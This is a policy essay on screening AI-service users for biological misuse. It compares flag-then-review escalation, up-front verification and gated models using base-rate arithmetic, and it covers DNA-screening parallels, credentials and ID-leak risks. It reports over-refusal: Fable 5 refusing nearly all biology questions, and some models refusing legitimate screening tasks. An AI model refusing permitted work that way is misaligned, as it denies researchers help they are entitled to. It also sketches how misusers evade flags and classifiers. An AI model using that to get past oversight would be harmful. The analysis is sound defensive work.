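There is little public evidence on how well account monitoring works. GovAI notes that current evaluations mostly test safeguards on the model rather than the whole system, which includes access controls and monitoring after release. *BioTIER* used only single questions, with no follow-up. The account review that Anthropic reported in September identified research efforts of potential concern, but nobody can calculate its sensitivity without knowing how many others it missed.

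### Where the comparison with DNA holds

For openly hazardous requests, a flag can largely serve the same purpose as a sequence match. The best AI services recognise these requests reliably, people broadly agree on which requests count as hazardous, and the request gives a reviewer something specific to ask about. Some services still perform badly, but some DNA providers do too.

A review also matters least for these requests, because a company can refuse them from almost everyone, as *BioTIER* recommends for the most dangerous content, and very few honest users will need an exception. DNA providers conduct legitimacy reviews because honest laboratories do order sequences of concern. The closest counterparts to those laboratories on an AI service are scientists who ask grey-zone questions.

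The analogy is weak for those scientists. If the company flags only signs of bad intent, a careful misuser can ask the same question as a student studying vaccines and get the same answer. Flagging the whole subject would catch the question, but would also send the student and much of the field to review. That may be justified for a very capable model, but it is closer to requiring a licence for virology than to questioning a customer about an unusual order.

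## How many misusers each design stops and how many others it burdens

No company knows how many of its users want help with a biological weapon, so comparing the designs numerically requires some invented figures. In the example below, the numbers of users and misusers, the error rates and the costs are illustrative unless a source is named. A misuser is someone who would use an AI service's help to cause serious biological harm, and everyone else counts as harmless.

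### Two checks in a row

Under risk-triggered escalation, a company stops a misuser only if an automated system flags them and a reviewer then refuses them. Let *s* be the share of misusers that the system flags (its sensitivity), and *r* the share of misusers that a reviewer would stop. If the two checks err independently, a flagged misuser is neither easier nor harder for a reviewer to recognise than any other, and:

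share of misusers stopped by escalation = *s* × *r*

share of misusers stopped by up-front review = *r*

Since *s* can't be more than 1, escalation never stops more misusers than the same reviewers would if they saw everyone. Its advantage is that the reviewers see far fewer people.

Doctors combine tests in the same way. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022) modelled an example for Covid in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*. A rapid test finds 70% of infections, and a laboratory test that finds 90% is then used to check each positive result. Together the tests find 63% of infections, fewer than either would alone, but false alarms fall from 3% of uninfected people with the rapid test to 0.06% with both. In a population of 100,000 with 50 infections, the laboratory runs only 3,034 tests.

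The order of the tests affects the amount of work but not the accuracy. If an AI company reviewed everyone and then refused only those whom its system had also flagged, it would stop the same people as under escalation but do vastly more work. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* points out that the second test can be more expensive or labour-intensive because fewer people need it, which is also a reason to reserve legitimacy reviews for flagged users.

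The second check can't catch anyone the first has missed. *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) describes a small model that screens photographs for diabetic eye disease and sends about half of them to a larger model. Of 298 test cases that needed a referral, the small model didn't pass on three, so the larger model never processed them.

### Ten million users, a hundred misusers

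Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 100 are misusers. Its system flags 60% of the misusers and 1% of everyone else. Reviewers stop 80% of the flagged misusers and refuse 5% of the flagged harmless users.

Under escalation, the system flags 60 misusers and about 100,000 harmless users. Reviewers stop 48 of those misusers and wrongly refuse about 5,000 of the harmless users. Of the 52 misusers who keep their access, 40 were never reviewed and 12 passed a review.

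If the company reviews everyone, it stops 80 misusers, but it carries out 10 million reviews and wrongly refuses about 500,000 people. Compared with escalation, that is about 309,000 extra reviews and 15,500 extra wrongful refusals for each extra misuser stopped. If each review takes half an hour, escalation needs about 28 full-time reviewers for a year and reviewing everyone needs about 2,800.

The numbers are so lopsided because the base rate, the share of misusers among all the people checked, is very low. A misuser is 60 times as likely as a harmless user to set off a flag, yet only about one flagged user in 1,700 is a misuser. Among the people refused after review, harmless people outnumber misusers by about 104 to one under escalation and by about 6,250 to one if the company reviews everyone.

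The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found the same problem when US agencies used lie detectors to look for spies. It considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included 10 spies, and assumed a test more accurate than it thought polygraphs could be in the field. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also implicate about 200 innocent employees for each spy caught. If the agency tested 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, most of those who failed would be guilty. The council found that the share of guilty people in the group tested affected the ratio of innocent to guilty people among those who failed far more than the test's accuracy or strictness did.

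A low base rate does not by itself keep the number of reviews small. If *p* is the share of misusers among all users and *f* the share of harmless users whom the system flags, then:

share of users sent to review = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Halving the number of misusers would save the company 30 of about 100,000 reviews, while halving the number of false flags would save it 50,000. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) applies the same formula to factory inspection. Only 8% of the images showed a defect, but the first stage forwarded 53% of all images to the second, and 85% of those forwarded were false alarms.

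### A gate on one model

The company could instead put its most capable biology help in a separate model and review everyone who applies to use it. If 200,000 people apply, including 90 of the 100 misusers, the reviewers stop 72 misusers and wrongly refuse about 10,000 harmless applicants. Compared with escalation, this design takes about 4,200 extra reviews for each extra misuser stopped, instead of 309,000.

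| Design | Misusers stopped | Reviews | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 48 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Review of everyone | 80 | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Gate on the biology model | 72 | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Gate, with escalation for everyone else | 77 | 298,000 | 15,000 |

The gate does well because misusers are more common among applicants, at about one in 2,200, than among all users, though the individual reviews are no more accurate. The National Research Council similarly found that giving polygraphs only to the FBI staff who could do the most damage, as had been proposed, would reduce the total number of false positives, but a truthful person who took the test would be just as likely to fail it. In the example, a harmless biologist who applies has a 5% chance of a wrongful refusal, while an average harmless user under escalation has a 0.05% chance.

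The result also depends on confining the hazardous help to the gated model, since misusers who can get it elsewhere won't apply. A gate alone stops more misusers than escalation alone only if the share who apply exceeds *s*, which is 60% in the example. If only half apply, the gate stops 40, fewer than escalation does.

Companies partly rely on classifiers for this confinement. At launch in June, Anthropic described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so anyone who gets a biology question past Fable 5's classifiers reaches the restricted capability without applying for access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest Mythos model as available only to vetted organisations, but restricting access this way works only as well as the classifiers on the public version.

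OpenAI's gated model differs more from its public one. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further on life sciences data, taught it not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, and relies on trusted access as the main safeguard. However, OpenAI also has a separate vetting scheme for its mainline models, which suggests that they can give some sensitive help too.

### When the questions look ordinary

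Now suppose most misusers ask ordinary-looking questions, so the system flags only 10% of misusers but still flags 1% of everyone else. Escalation then stops 8 misusers instead of 48, with the same 100,000 reviews and 5,000 wrongful refusals. Reviewing everyone still stops 80. The gate still stops 72, provided misusers can't get the same help elsewhere by asking ordinary-looking questions.

This is the strongest numerical case for up-front verification, but it is much stronger for the gate than for reviewing everyone. Compared with this weaker form of escalation, the gate requires about 1,600 extra reviews for each extra misuser stopped, while reviewing everyone requires about 137,500.

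A company could also flag a whole subject. If that caught 90% of misusers and 2% of everyone else, escalation would stop 72 misusers with about 200,000 reviews and 10,000 wrongful refusals, the same result as the gate. A broad enough flag and a well-placed gate can therefore send much the same people to review. The remaining difference is whether the review comes before or after their first question.

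The company may not know which situation it is in. In either case, its reviewers see about 100,000 flagged users, nearly all harmless. If they stop only eight misusers, there may have been few to find, or the flag may have missed most of them. The retinopathy paper recommends auditing missed cases after deployment. That works when a disease is fairly common, but misusers are rare. In the original example, the system leaves 40 misusers among 9.9 million unflagged users, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would have only a 4% chance of including even one misuser.

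### How small error rates accumulate

A company usually measures false positives per query, but a person who uses the service every day sends many queries. If each harmless query has a chance *q* of setting off a flag, and the errors are independent, then:

chance of at least one false flag in *n* queries = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives a realistic value for *q*. It describes an improved version of Anthropic's filter that refused 0.05% of queries in ordinary use, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. The filter itself has two stages. The first check uses little compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. Some of the refusals were presumably correct, but dangerous queries are rare, so 0.05% is a fair approximation of the false-positive rate.

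At that rate, about 1% of harmless users would have been flagged at least once after 20 queries, 9.5% after 200 and 39% after 1,000. At the older rate of 0.38%, more than half would have been flagged after 200. If a single flag led to a review and every user sent 200 queries, the company would have to review about 950,000 people instead of 100,000.

An AI company could wait for a second flag before opening a review. Only about 0.5% of harmless users would reach two flags after 200 queries, but 9% would after 1,000. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, shows how quickly such a safeguard can weaken as data accumulate. Suppose a system tracks 1,000 indicators, each with a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person, and raises an alert at 15 matches. An innocent person would almost never match 15 particular indicators, but any 15 trigger an alert, so the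 system would flag about 226 of a million innocent people. The company can limit the problem by counting flags over a fixed period, although it would then be slower to notice a project that someone spreads over many months.

Shared accounts accumulate flags faster still. If 50 people in one organisation send 200 queries each, the chance of at least one false flag is 99%. For its cybersecurity models, OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation that exceeds its thresholds unless the organisation gives each user a separate identifier. Identifiers let OpenAI suspend one person instead, after warnings and a human review.

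False flags are unlikely to be independent, because a virologist's questions resemble one another. Suppose the same 0.05% average false-flag rate comes entirely from 1% of users, each of whose queries has a 5% chance of being flagged. After 200 queries each, the company would have falsely flagged nearly all of those users, about ten times each, and no one else. Assuming independence therefore overstates how many people the company flags and understates the burden on each of them.

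Fable 5 was an extreme case of this at launch. Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, but the testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

### When a review is worth its cost

Whether a company should review a group depends on how the harm it expects to prevent compares with the cost of the reviews. Imagine picking one person at random from the group. There is a chance *p* that the person is a misuser and a chance *r* that the review would stop them, which would avert harm worth *H*. The review costs *c* whoever they are. There is also a chance 1 − *p* that the person is harmless, a chance *w* that the reviewer wrongly refuses them, and a loss *L* if that happens. The review is worth doing when:

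*p* × *r* × *H* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *L*

Suppose a review costs $50, including the user's time, and a wrongful refusal costs $1,000. If *r* is 80% and *w* is 5%, the right-hand side comes to about $100, half for the review and half for the risk of refusing someone harmless. The harm averted must then exceed $125 divided by *p*.

| Group | Share who are misusers | *H* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
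| Flagged users | 1 in 1,700 | $210,000 |
| Applicants to the biology model | 1 in 2,200 | $280,000 |
| All users | 1 in 100,000 | $12.5 million |
| Users without a flag | 1 in 250,000 | $31 million |

A company that already reviews flagged users and is considering reviewing the rest should use the last row, not the row for all users. Its reviews already catch the misusers who are easiest to find, so each additional review achieves less.

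*H* is the damage from a pandemic multiplied by the chance that a misuser would cause one with the service's help and would not have managed it otherwise, so it is much smaller than the damage itself. If the damage were $10 trillion and the chance one in a million, *H* would be $10 million, enough to justify reviewing flagged users and applicants but not everyone. If the chance were one in 10,000, *H* would be $1 billion, which would easily justify reviewing everyone.

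A large possible harm doesn't by itself justify reviewing everyone, because the expected benefit of a review is *H* multiplied by *p* and *r*, and nobody knows *p* or *r* well. If *H* is $1 billion, there are 100 misusers and reviewers stop 80% of them, reviewing an average user brings an expected benefit of $8,000 for a cost of $100. If there is only one misuser and reviewers have a 5% chance of stopping them, the expected benefit is $5. The second case is plausible if the person to worry about is a working scientist with good credentials, and if reviewers can't recognise such people at all, the review isn't worthwhile at any value of *H*.

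A large *H* also strengthens the case for every other precaution. In the example, extending reviews from flagged users to everyone would cost about $990 million, counting the wrongful refusals, and would stop 32 more misusers. If the company could use some of that money to raise the flag's sensitivity from 60% to 80%, escalation would stop 16 more misusers with hardly any extra reviews. The company would have to compare the two uses of the money, because the size of *H* doesn't determine which is better.

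*L* varies as well. Anthropic accepted many false positives on Fable 5 at launch because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. A weaker model answered the blocked questions, so users usually lost little from each false positive. Refusing a research group that needs the stronger model to develop a vaccine could cost far more than $1,000, and part of that loss would be to the public's defences against disease.

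The National Research Council advised against settling polygraph policy with a formal calculation of this kind, because it thought the evidence for many of the inputs was too weak and saw no scientific way to weigh staff morale against the chance of catching a spy. It thought agencies could still put rough limits on the base rate. The FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history, so even if the true number was ten times as high, spies were still very rare. An AI company could similarly rule out that 1% of its users are planning biological attacks. But the example gives opposite answers for one misuser in 100,000 and one in 10 million, and a limit that rough leaves both rates possible.

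If a company has too few reviewers for everyone who passes the test, the rule implies that it should start where *p* is highest, other things being equal. William Press of the University of Texas at Austin proposed focusing less heavily on high-risk people in airport security. According to Scientific American, he would screen a traveller who is nine times as likely as average to be a terrorist only three times as often, partly because officers otherwise keep screening the same innocent people. The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng objected that the formula can produce probabilities greater than one, and added that if officers can pick only one person and their risk estimates are perfect, they should pick the riskiest. An AI company can keep a record of past reviews, which removes much of Press's reason for focusing less on high-risk people. But its risk estimates will be far from perfect,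 so it would be sensible to review some people at random too.

### Correlated errors, adaptation and repeat attempts

The formula *s* × *r* assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical researchers often assume this because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers don't usually report how their tests depend on one another. In an AI service, careless misusers might be easier for both the flag and the reviewer to catch. If the flag catches 60 of 100 misusers and reviewers stop 90% of those instead of 80%, escalation stops 54 instead of 48. Reviewers could also stop fewer than 80% of flagged misusers, if those misusers are scientists with excellent credentials. If reviewers would stop 80 of the 100 when checking all of them, escalation must stop between 40 and 60, however the errors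 are related.

Correlation is a bigger problem when a company uses one AI model to check another's flags. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, warns that two checks built on the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs. In the worst case, the second check repeats the first one's mistakes and only adds delay. The company in the example would then refuse all 100,000 harmless users its system had flagged.

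The reviewer's success rate, *r*, may also differ between the designs. People who search for rare things, such as weapons in luggage, tend to miss a larger share of them than people who search for common things. A reviewer under escalation would see a misuser about once in 1,700 cases, while a reviewer who checked everyone would see one in 100,000. If *r* fell from 80% to 48% for the second reviewer, reviewing everyone would stop no more misusers than escalation does.

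Misusers can adapt to any of these designs. They may learn which questions attract flags, which lowers *s*, or which kinds of application succeed, which lowers *r*. Verification might also deter some misusers from trying, but the example does not count them as stopped by up-front review.

A refused applicant can apply again. If each review independently stops 80% of misusers, a misuser who applies up to three times has a 49% chance of getting through. Verifying identity lets the company recognise a repeat applicant and treat the new application as a continuation of the earlier one.

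## What a review can establish, and whether it comes in time

Nobody has measured how often a legitimacy review stops someone with a harmful purpose, so the 80% in the example above is an assumption, and all of the designs depend on it. A reviewer wants to know who the user is, whether they could do the work they describe, and what they intend. Documents can answer the first question and much of the second, but a reviewer can only infer intent.

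### What each kind of evidence shows

| Evidence | Identity | Competence | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ID | Good | None | None |
| Affiliation | Fairly good, if the institution confirms it | Some | Weak |
| Publications | Weak, since people share names | Good | Weak, though they can show a long-standing interest |
| Biosafety approval | Some | Fairly good | Some, because another person has read the plan |
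| Stated purpose | None | Some, if it is detailed | A claim that the reviewer can test |

Reviewers rely most on a customer's affiliation. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, report that every DNA provider they consulted considers affiliation. They draw on the experience of IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva that publishes standard forms for checking customers. An affiliation gives the reviewer someone to call, but it doesn't show that the institution knows about the project. Reviewers usually check whether the customer's email address matches the institution. Providers told Carter and colleagues that legitimate researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses, even at well-established universities.

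A well-known name can also cut the review short. In an exercise described in NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, the agency placed twelve orders containing viral sequences, and three went through without follow-up. One reason was that a provider recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. The provider was right about NIST, but someone at a famous laboratory who intended misuse would benefit from the same trust.

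Publications show that someone can do the work and has done something like it before. An expert is more likely to have an honest reason for asking, but is also more able to do harm.

Biosafety approval is stronger evidence than a publication history. The *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023), which the US health department (HHS) issued alongside ASPR's guidance, treats documents showing internal approval of a project as potentially sufficient on their own, but a publication history as needing support, such as a research plan. In an early draft of its form, IBBIS asked every established institution for a biosafety officer's signature. It then learned that some highly reputable laboratories, including some funded by the Institut Pasteur, have no formal approval process. Approval also suits AI use less well than DNA orders, because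 biosafety committees review experiments, and a scientist may ask a model questions months before there is an experiment to review.

The only direct evidence of intent is the user's own statement of purpose. According to Carter and colleagues, DNA customers often put down only "research purposes". Longer descriptions can be hard to judge too. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess sequences from several pathogens and came away with new respect for professional screeners. A statement is most useful when the reviewer compares it with the other information available. For example, HHS lists a proposed use that doesn't match the customer's job as a warning sign. This comparison may expose a careless liar, but it won't catch someone who uses their real job as a cover story.

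### A test of AI and human reviewers

In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI models and people check this kind of evidence. They built 41 customer profiles from real researchers' publications, patents and news coverage, and paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. In 27 profiles, the researcher or their company had already worked on such sequences. In seven more, the researcher had done so at an institution on the US government's export restriction list. The last seven profiles described life scientists who had not worked on such sequences, so the order did not fit their record.

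For each customer, the screeners had five tasks:

1. Confirm that the customer currently works at the institution they named.
2. Confirm that the institution does life sciences work.
3. Confirm that the customer's email domain belongs to it.
4. Check the customer and the institution against sanctions and export control lists.
5. Find earlier work related to the order.

On the first four, they could raise a flag, clear the customer or say that the evidence was insufficient. Acelas and colleagues tested five models with web search, with and without access to specialised databases. Two of the paper's coauthors, who both work on customer screening, did the same tasks by hand. The study left out several other models, including GPT-5, because they often refused the tasks on biosecurity grounds.

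The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the databases, made the right choice 90.2% of the time, and the humans 89.0%. With four choices for each of 41 customers, they differed by about two choices, which is too small a gap to show that either was better. On an overall score that included the quality of sources, the model got 89.8% and the humans 79.7%. But Acelas and colleagues had refined the models' instructions over many rounds and given the humans no special training. AI assistance cut the cost per customer from about $14 to just over $1. All the models came out before November 2025, so current ones may well do better.

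Acelas and colleagues also examined 126 wrong choices by models and humans. In 40% of them, the screener did not follow the criteria, for instance by not flagging a personal email address used by an otherwise reputable researcher in China. In 26%, the screener missed information that others had found, such as a move to another institution. Another 21% were blank or incomplete answers, and 11% were ambiguous cases. Only one error came from misreading a source. Clearer instructions and more thorough searches could probably prevent many of these mistakes.

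None of the 41 customers was lying, however. In a small separate test, Acelas and colleagues used a fabricated customer whose supposed employer resembled a real biotechnology company. All ten combinations of model and tools caught most of the warning signs, but eight used accurate information about the real company to clear the fake one. The study also did not test the decision to ship or refuse. Its 90% therefore measures how accurately screeners check records, not the share of misusers that a review stops.

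### Four difficult applicants

An independent researcher with a sound project can pass a DNA provider's review. HHS gives the example of an amateur biologist who orders DNA to her home, unaware that parts of the order could form sequences of concern from a plant virus. She sends the provider a research plan, several peer-reviewed articles and a newspaper clipping about her part in a synthetic biology event, and the provider fills the order. On an AI service, escalation would suit her best, because she could work normally until a question was flagged and then explain that question. This works only if the company reviews individuals, which Anthropic and OpenAI do not yet do for biology. Up-front review through institutions would exclude her unless she found a sponsor. Under a mixed design, she would pass the identity check and keep the general model, but she would still need a sponsor to use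 the restricted one.

A reviewer can confirm a student's name and university in minutes, but most students have no publications or grants to check. Under escalation, a student flagged for a question from a vaccine course could name the course, which is easy to check. Up-front verification would make many students depend on a supervisor. Anthropic's plan for scientists and OpenAI's academic plan already work through the head of a laboratory, so each company relies on that person to know the student. A mixed design would ask most students only for identification, since coursework rarely needs a restricted model.

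A credentialed insider with a harmful purpose is the hardest case, because all their documents are genuine. They could pass an up-front review or never set off a flag, and if they did set one off, the same documents would support an innocent explanation. A mixed design gives the company their name from the start, but its full review has the same weakness. The reviewer's best chance is to ask one of the insider's colleagues, such as a biosafety officer, who may know that the stated project doesn't exist. An insider with a real project on the same pathogen would pass even that check. Under every design, a review could stop almost none of these people. Narrow access and later monitoring would then matter more than the review.

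A start-up with no track record may look much like a front company. For unfamiliar institutions, IBBIS recommends confirming at least two of four things: that the institution is an established legal entity, provides biosafety oversight or training, has a life sciences mission, and holds a regulatory approval or certification for work with biological materials. Given time, someone intent on misuse could arrange some of these, so the founders' own histories may be more informative. Escalation lets the start-up begin work at once, but the reviewer has little information about it when a flag comes. Up-front review gives the reviewer time to investigate, but a delay at that stage could hurt a small firm. Under a mixed design, the reviewer could verify the founders immediately and open restricted subjects as the firm acquires a laboratory, partners and a track record.

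### Answers that are already out

A DNA provider has time to investigate an order. Gene-length DNA takes about a week to deliver, although short pieces can arrive within 24 hours, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025). HHS advises providers to keep an order pending until they have received and reviewed enough information. Companies told Acelas that reviewing a flagged order can take trained staff several hours (*AI to screen DNA orders*). That delay is tolerable when the customer expects to wait a week, but a chatbot answers in seconds, and the AI company can't take the answer back.

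Escalation can therefore withhold only the answers that the user has not yet received. Suppose a misuser needs answers to 20 questions, and each question independently has a 10% chance of setting off a flag. On average, they would receive about eight answers before the first flag, and they would have a 12% chance of receiving all 20. If the chance of a flag were 30%, they would receive about two on average. These figures are invented, but they show how much the number of answers received depends on the chance that a single question sets off a flag. If the company waits for several flags before it opens a review, the misuser will have received more answers by then.

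Up-front review happens before the AI answers any questions, but the reviewer sees only a general plan and can't foresee a change of purpose. Someone who applies honestly and forms a harmful plan a year later has already passed the review.

### Holding, answering in part and reviewing later

Holding the flagged answer until the review ends is the closest equivalent to keeping a DNA order pending. In the earlier example, about 1,700 honest users would wait for each misuser. The wait could be short if the evidence is public. In Acelas and colleagues' test, a model's search and a person's review of its report together took about three minutes, but the test stopped before anyone had to contact the customer. Carter and colleagues report that providers can struggle to reach biosafety officials while the customer grows impatient. For an AI agent partway through a long task, holding one answer could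 also stall every step that depends on it.

The extra safety review that Wybitul suggests for borderline answers might take only seconds if software did it. But the review would provide no information about the user unless the software could also check their credentials.

Users lose less by waiting for a review if they get a partial answer in the meantime. In HHS's example of the amateur biologist, the provider offers to supply the parts of her order that contain no sequence of concern if she can't explain the rest. An AI company could similarly explain the general principles and withhold the restricted detail until a reviewer clears it. Wybitul also mentions answering with a steered model, which its developer has adjusted to avoid certain content. Deciding what to leave out is difficult. Screening software can identify the stretch of DNA that matched, but a grey-zone answer may have no single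 hazardous part, and several partial answers may add up to a complete one.

Reviewing an answer after the user has received it doesn't delay honest users. This is easiest to defend when a harmful project would take many exchanges and each answer adds little, because a review the next day could still interrupt most of the project. It is a poor choice when a single answer, such as a finished protein design, contains most of what a misuser needs. A company could reasonably hold complete designs and detailed protocols for review before releasing them, give partial answers to grey-zone questions, and use later review to look for patterns that appear only across an account's exchanges.

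### What a clearance should cover, and for how long

Once a user passes the review, the company has to decide what they may do. DNA policy has faced a similar choice. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that when the US government consulted on its screening guidance, some respondents wanted to prescreen customers first and others wanted to start with sequences.

Clearing a person is simplest, but it would let an expert on plant toxins ask about human viruses, and it gives an insider the most opportunity for misuse. Clearing a topic is narrower and software can enforce it, but it doesn't check why the user is asking. Clearing a project gives the company a purpose to compare with each question, but research changes direction. Carter and colleagues note that even detailed institutional approvals don't list every contributor or every sequence.

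A workable clearance could name a person and a set of approved subjects, and keep the project on file to compare with the person's questions. A question outside the approved subjects would need a new review. A question within them that seemed odd for the project would count towards a flag but wouldn't be blocked, because the scientist might be following up a surprising result.

Some evidence also goes out of date faster than the rest. People rarely change their names, but they often change jobs, and a purpose can change in a week. When Acelas and colleagues chose academic researchers for their test, they used only papers published after 2021 so that the affiliations were more likely to be current. They also mention a proposal to approve customers for specific sequences and re-verify them periodically. EBRC notes that the 2024 US framework had suppliers renew their attestations every year,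 and rechecking a user's affiliation every year would be a reasonable starting point too. Clearance for a project could end when the project does. Access should end as soon as a user leaves the laboratory, but the company will know only if the institution tells it or if it keeps checking.

### Credentials that work in more than one place

A scientist who has passed one AI company's checks generally has to start again with the next company, and with each DNA provider. Carter and colleagues would like a pre-approval that the scientist could take from one to another, perhaps issued by an institution, a government or a new independent certifier.

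They identify several systems that could be built on. One is the ORCID number that many researchers already have. Anyone can register for one, so it would need an added identity check. Another is the data passport developed by the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which carries a researcher's permissions to use genomic data. A British proposal called SCAN, for automated screening of access to biological tools, might also create approvals that DNA providers could accept.

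SecureDNA, which provides sequence screening software, has piloted exemption certificates that build a biosafety officer's approval into the screening process. EBRC describes a similar option, in which trusted customers would receive a certificate for ordering certain types of sequences of concern.

This arrangement could ease the timing problem for AI. If a flagged user already held a suitable certificate, the service could check it quickly and answer without a hold. As with up-front verification, the reviewer would have done the slow work before the question arrived, but only users who expected to need a certificate would have applied for one. An AI certificate would have to list subjects, whereas a DNA certificate can list sequences, so companies would first have to agree on where each subject begins and ends.

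A mistake in granting a portable credential would also affect every service that accepts it. People can share credentials, as *BioTIER* warns, and a borrowed one would be more useful if every service accepted it. The issuer would need a way to cancel it everywhere at once. Separate reviews waste a lot of honest scientists' time, but if five companies each examine an applicant, one may notice something the others missed. With a shared credential, there might be no further review until it expires or a flag appears.

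## Privacy, exclusion and movement to services that do not check

If a scientist sends a passport scan to five AI companies, it could be stolen from any of them. The scientist may decide that access to a better model is worth the risk. Most users would gain nothing from sending theirs, because they never ask for anything that needs a review.

### Names and conversations

If a company verifies everyone in advance, it knows the name of every user, including people who only want help writing a letter. With escalation, the company identifies only users whose questions raise concern, so most people stay anonymous, but software has to scan everyone's questions to find those users.

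Supporters of up-front verification also want monitoring after approval, so verified users would still have their conversations read. For an average user, the most intrusive option is probably to check everyone's identity and also monitor accounts, because every stored conversation would then be linked to a verified name.

A classifier that reads a question and stores nothing intrudes fairly little on privacy. But account monitoring needs stored conversations, which other people can demand. In December 2025 a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to its opponents in a copyright case, according to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* Within three months the demand had grown to more than 100 million.

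Police have also used warrants to find out who typed a particular phrase into a search engine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, expects similar demands for chatbot logs. It wants AI companies to fight bulk orders in court, warn users before complying, and publish how many demands they receive. A warrant for chatbot logs would reveal much more if the company had verified every user's name.

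*BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a paper on how robust models' refusals are, cites a call for biosecurity monitoring that does not require reading what users write. A company could instead track the volume of requests or the use of certain tools. But these signals would usually reveal even less about a grey-zone query than its wording, which already reveals too little.

Civil-liberties groups have mostly campaigned against identity checks. EFF (2026) opposes all mandatory age-verification laws, including the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would require AI chatbots to verify every user's age. EFF argues that companies could link each conversation to a verified identity, and that people who avoid identifying themselves, such as undocumented immigrants and survivors of abuse, would lose access. It adds that only the biggest companies could afford the checks. Fight for the Future (2026), which leads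 a coalition of more than 90 groups, warned in April that mandatory ID checks would end online anonymity.

These campaigns are about age checks that a law would impose on everybody. The same objections apply to verifying every chatbot user for biosecurity. They are much weaker against verifying only the people who apply to use a specialised model, because everyone else can keep using the general model anonymously.

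### Leaked documents

On 1 September 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a criminal service was selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada. The scans appeared to come from IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks documents for businesses such as car rental firms and cannabis dispensaries. The FBI opened an inquiry the same day. The company's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to part of its systems from 4 April to 2 September, but does not give the number of people affected.

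*88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* (Paganini, 2026) describes a count of 88 incidents since 2011 by Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software and so has an interest in the subject. Thirty-seven of them have happened since January 2024. In 41 of the 88, the leaked material included identity documents, selfies or biometric data, which people can't replace as they would a password. Some of the largest reported leaks are contested. *Data leak at digital identity verification provider exposes 1 billion records* (Bîzgă, 2026) reports that researchers attributed an open database to the verification company IDMerit, but according to Biometric Update, IDMerit disputes the report. Even without the contested cases, the record is bad enough that a company should expect some of the documents it collects to leak eventually.

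Schneier on Security's *One Million Passports Leaked Online* (2026) draws a lesson from a leak of passports that people had shown to cannabis dispensaries: a valuable document was at risk because people had used it for a fairly trivial purpose. Requiring a passport for homework help would repeat that mistake, though the requirement is easier to justify for a model that can design viruses.

A biology programme would also hold information that a dispensary doesn't, including research plans and records of who works on which pathogen. If this information were stolen, it could help the people the check is meant to stop.

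### Collecting less

Anthropic has an outside company, Persona, collect and hold the ID and selfie. Anthropic can look at the records when needed, such as for an appeal, but doesn't copy the images. It also promises to ask for the minimum information and not to train models on it. Someone who broke into Persona would get the documents but not the conversations. The documents may be no safer with an outside company, though, since IDScan.net was an outside verifier too. Persona is also on Mysterium's list, but for exposing its own website configuration, which is much less serious than losing customers' passports.

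The verifier could delete the images after the check and keep only the name and the result. That would limit the damage from a leak, but companies often keep documents to handle disputes. In October 2025 Discord said that about 70,000 users might have had photos of their government IDs exposed. The Record reports that an outside vendor had used the photos to review users' appeals of decisions about their age.

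A more ambitious remedy is a proof that reveals only that the user is eligible. A university could sign a digital credential stating that its holder works in an approved virology laboratory. The scientist's phone could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show an AI company that it holds a valid credential without revealing the scientist's name, so the company would have no identity document to lose.

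Methods that protect privacy already work for DNA orders. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how SecureDNA compares a customer's sequence with a database of hazards without revealing either to the other side. Similar methods for checking people are less developed. IFP reports that Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, is supporting a credential that researchers could use with both DNA providers and AI platforms. Anthropic's identity check does not accept mobile driving licences, which can let people show some details and withhold others.

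Eligibility proofs also lose some benefits of verification, because a company that never learns a user's name can't trace misuse to a person or easily recognise someone it has banned. The university could keep the name and disclose it under a court order, and the credential could give each service a fixed pseudonym for the user so that bans still work. The university, which already knows who its staff are, would then hold the sensitive record.

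### Researchers who are stopped

Flagging a subject mostly affects the people who work on it. A cancer biologist may go months without asking about a pathogen, but researchers who study Lassa fever will mention one in nearly every conversation. Reducing false flags across all users may do little for those researchers if most of the improvement comes from health and classroom questions, as it did with Fable 5 in August.

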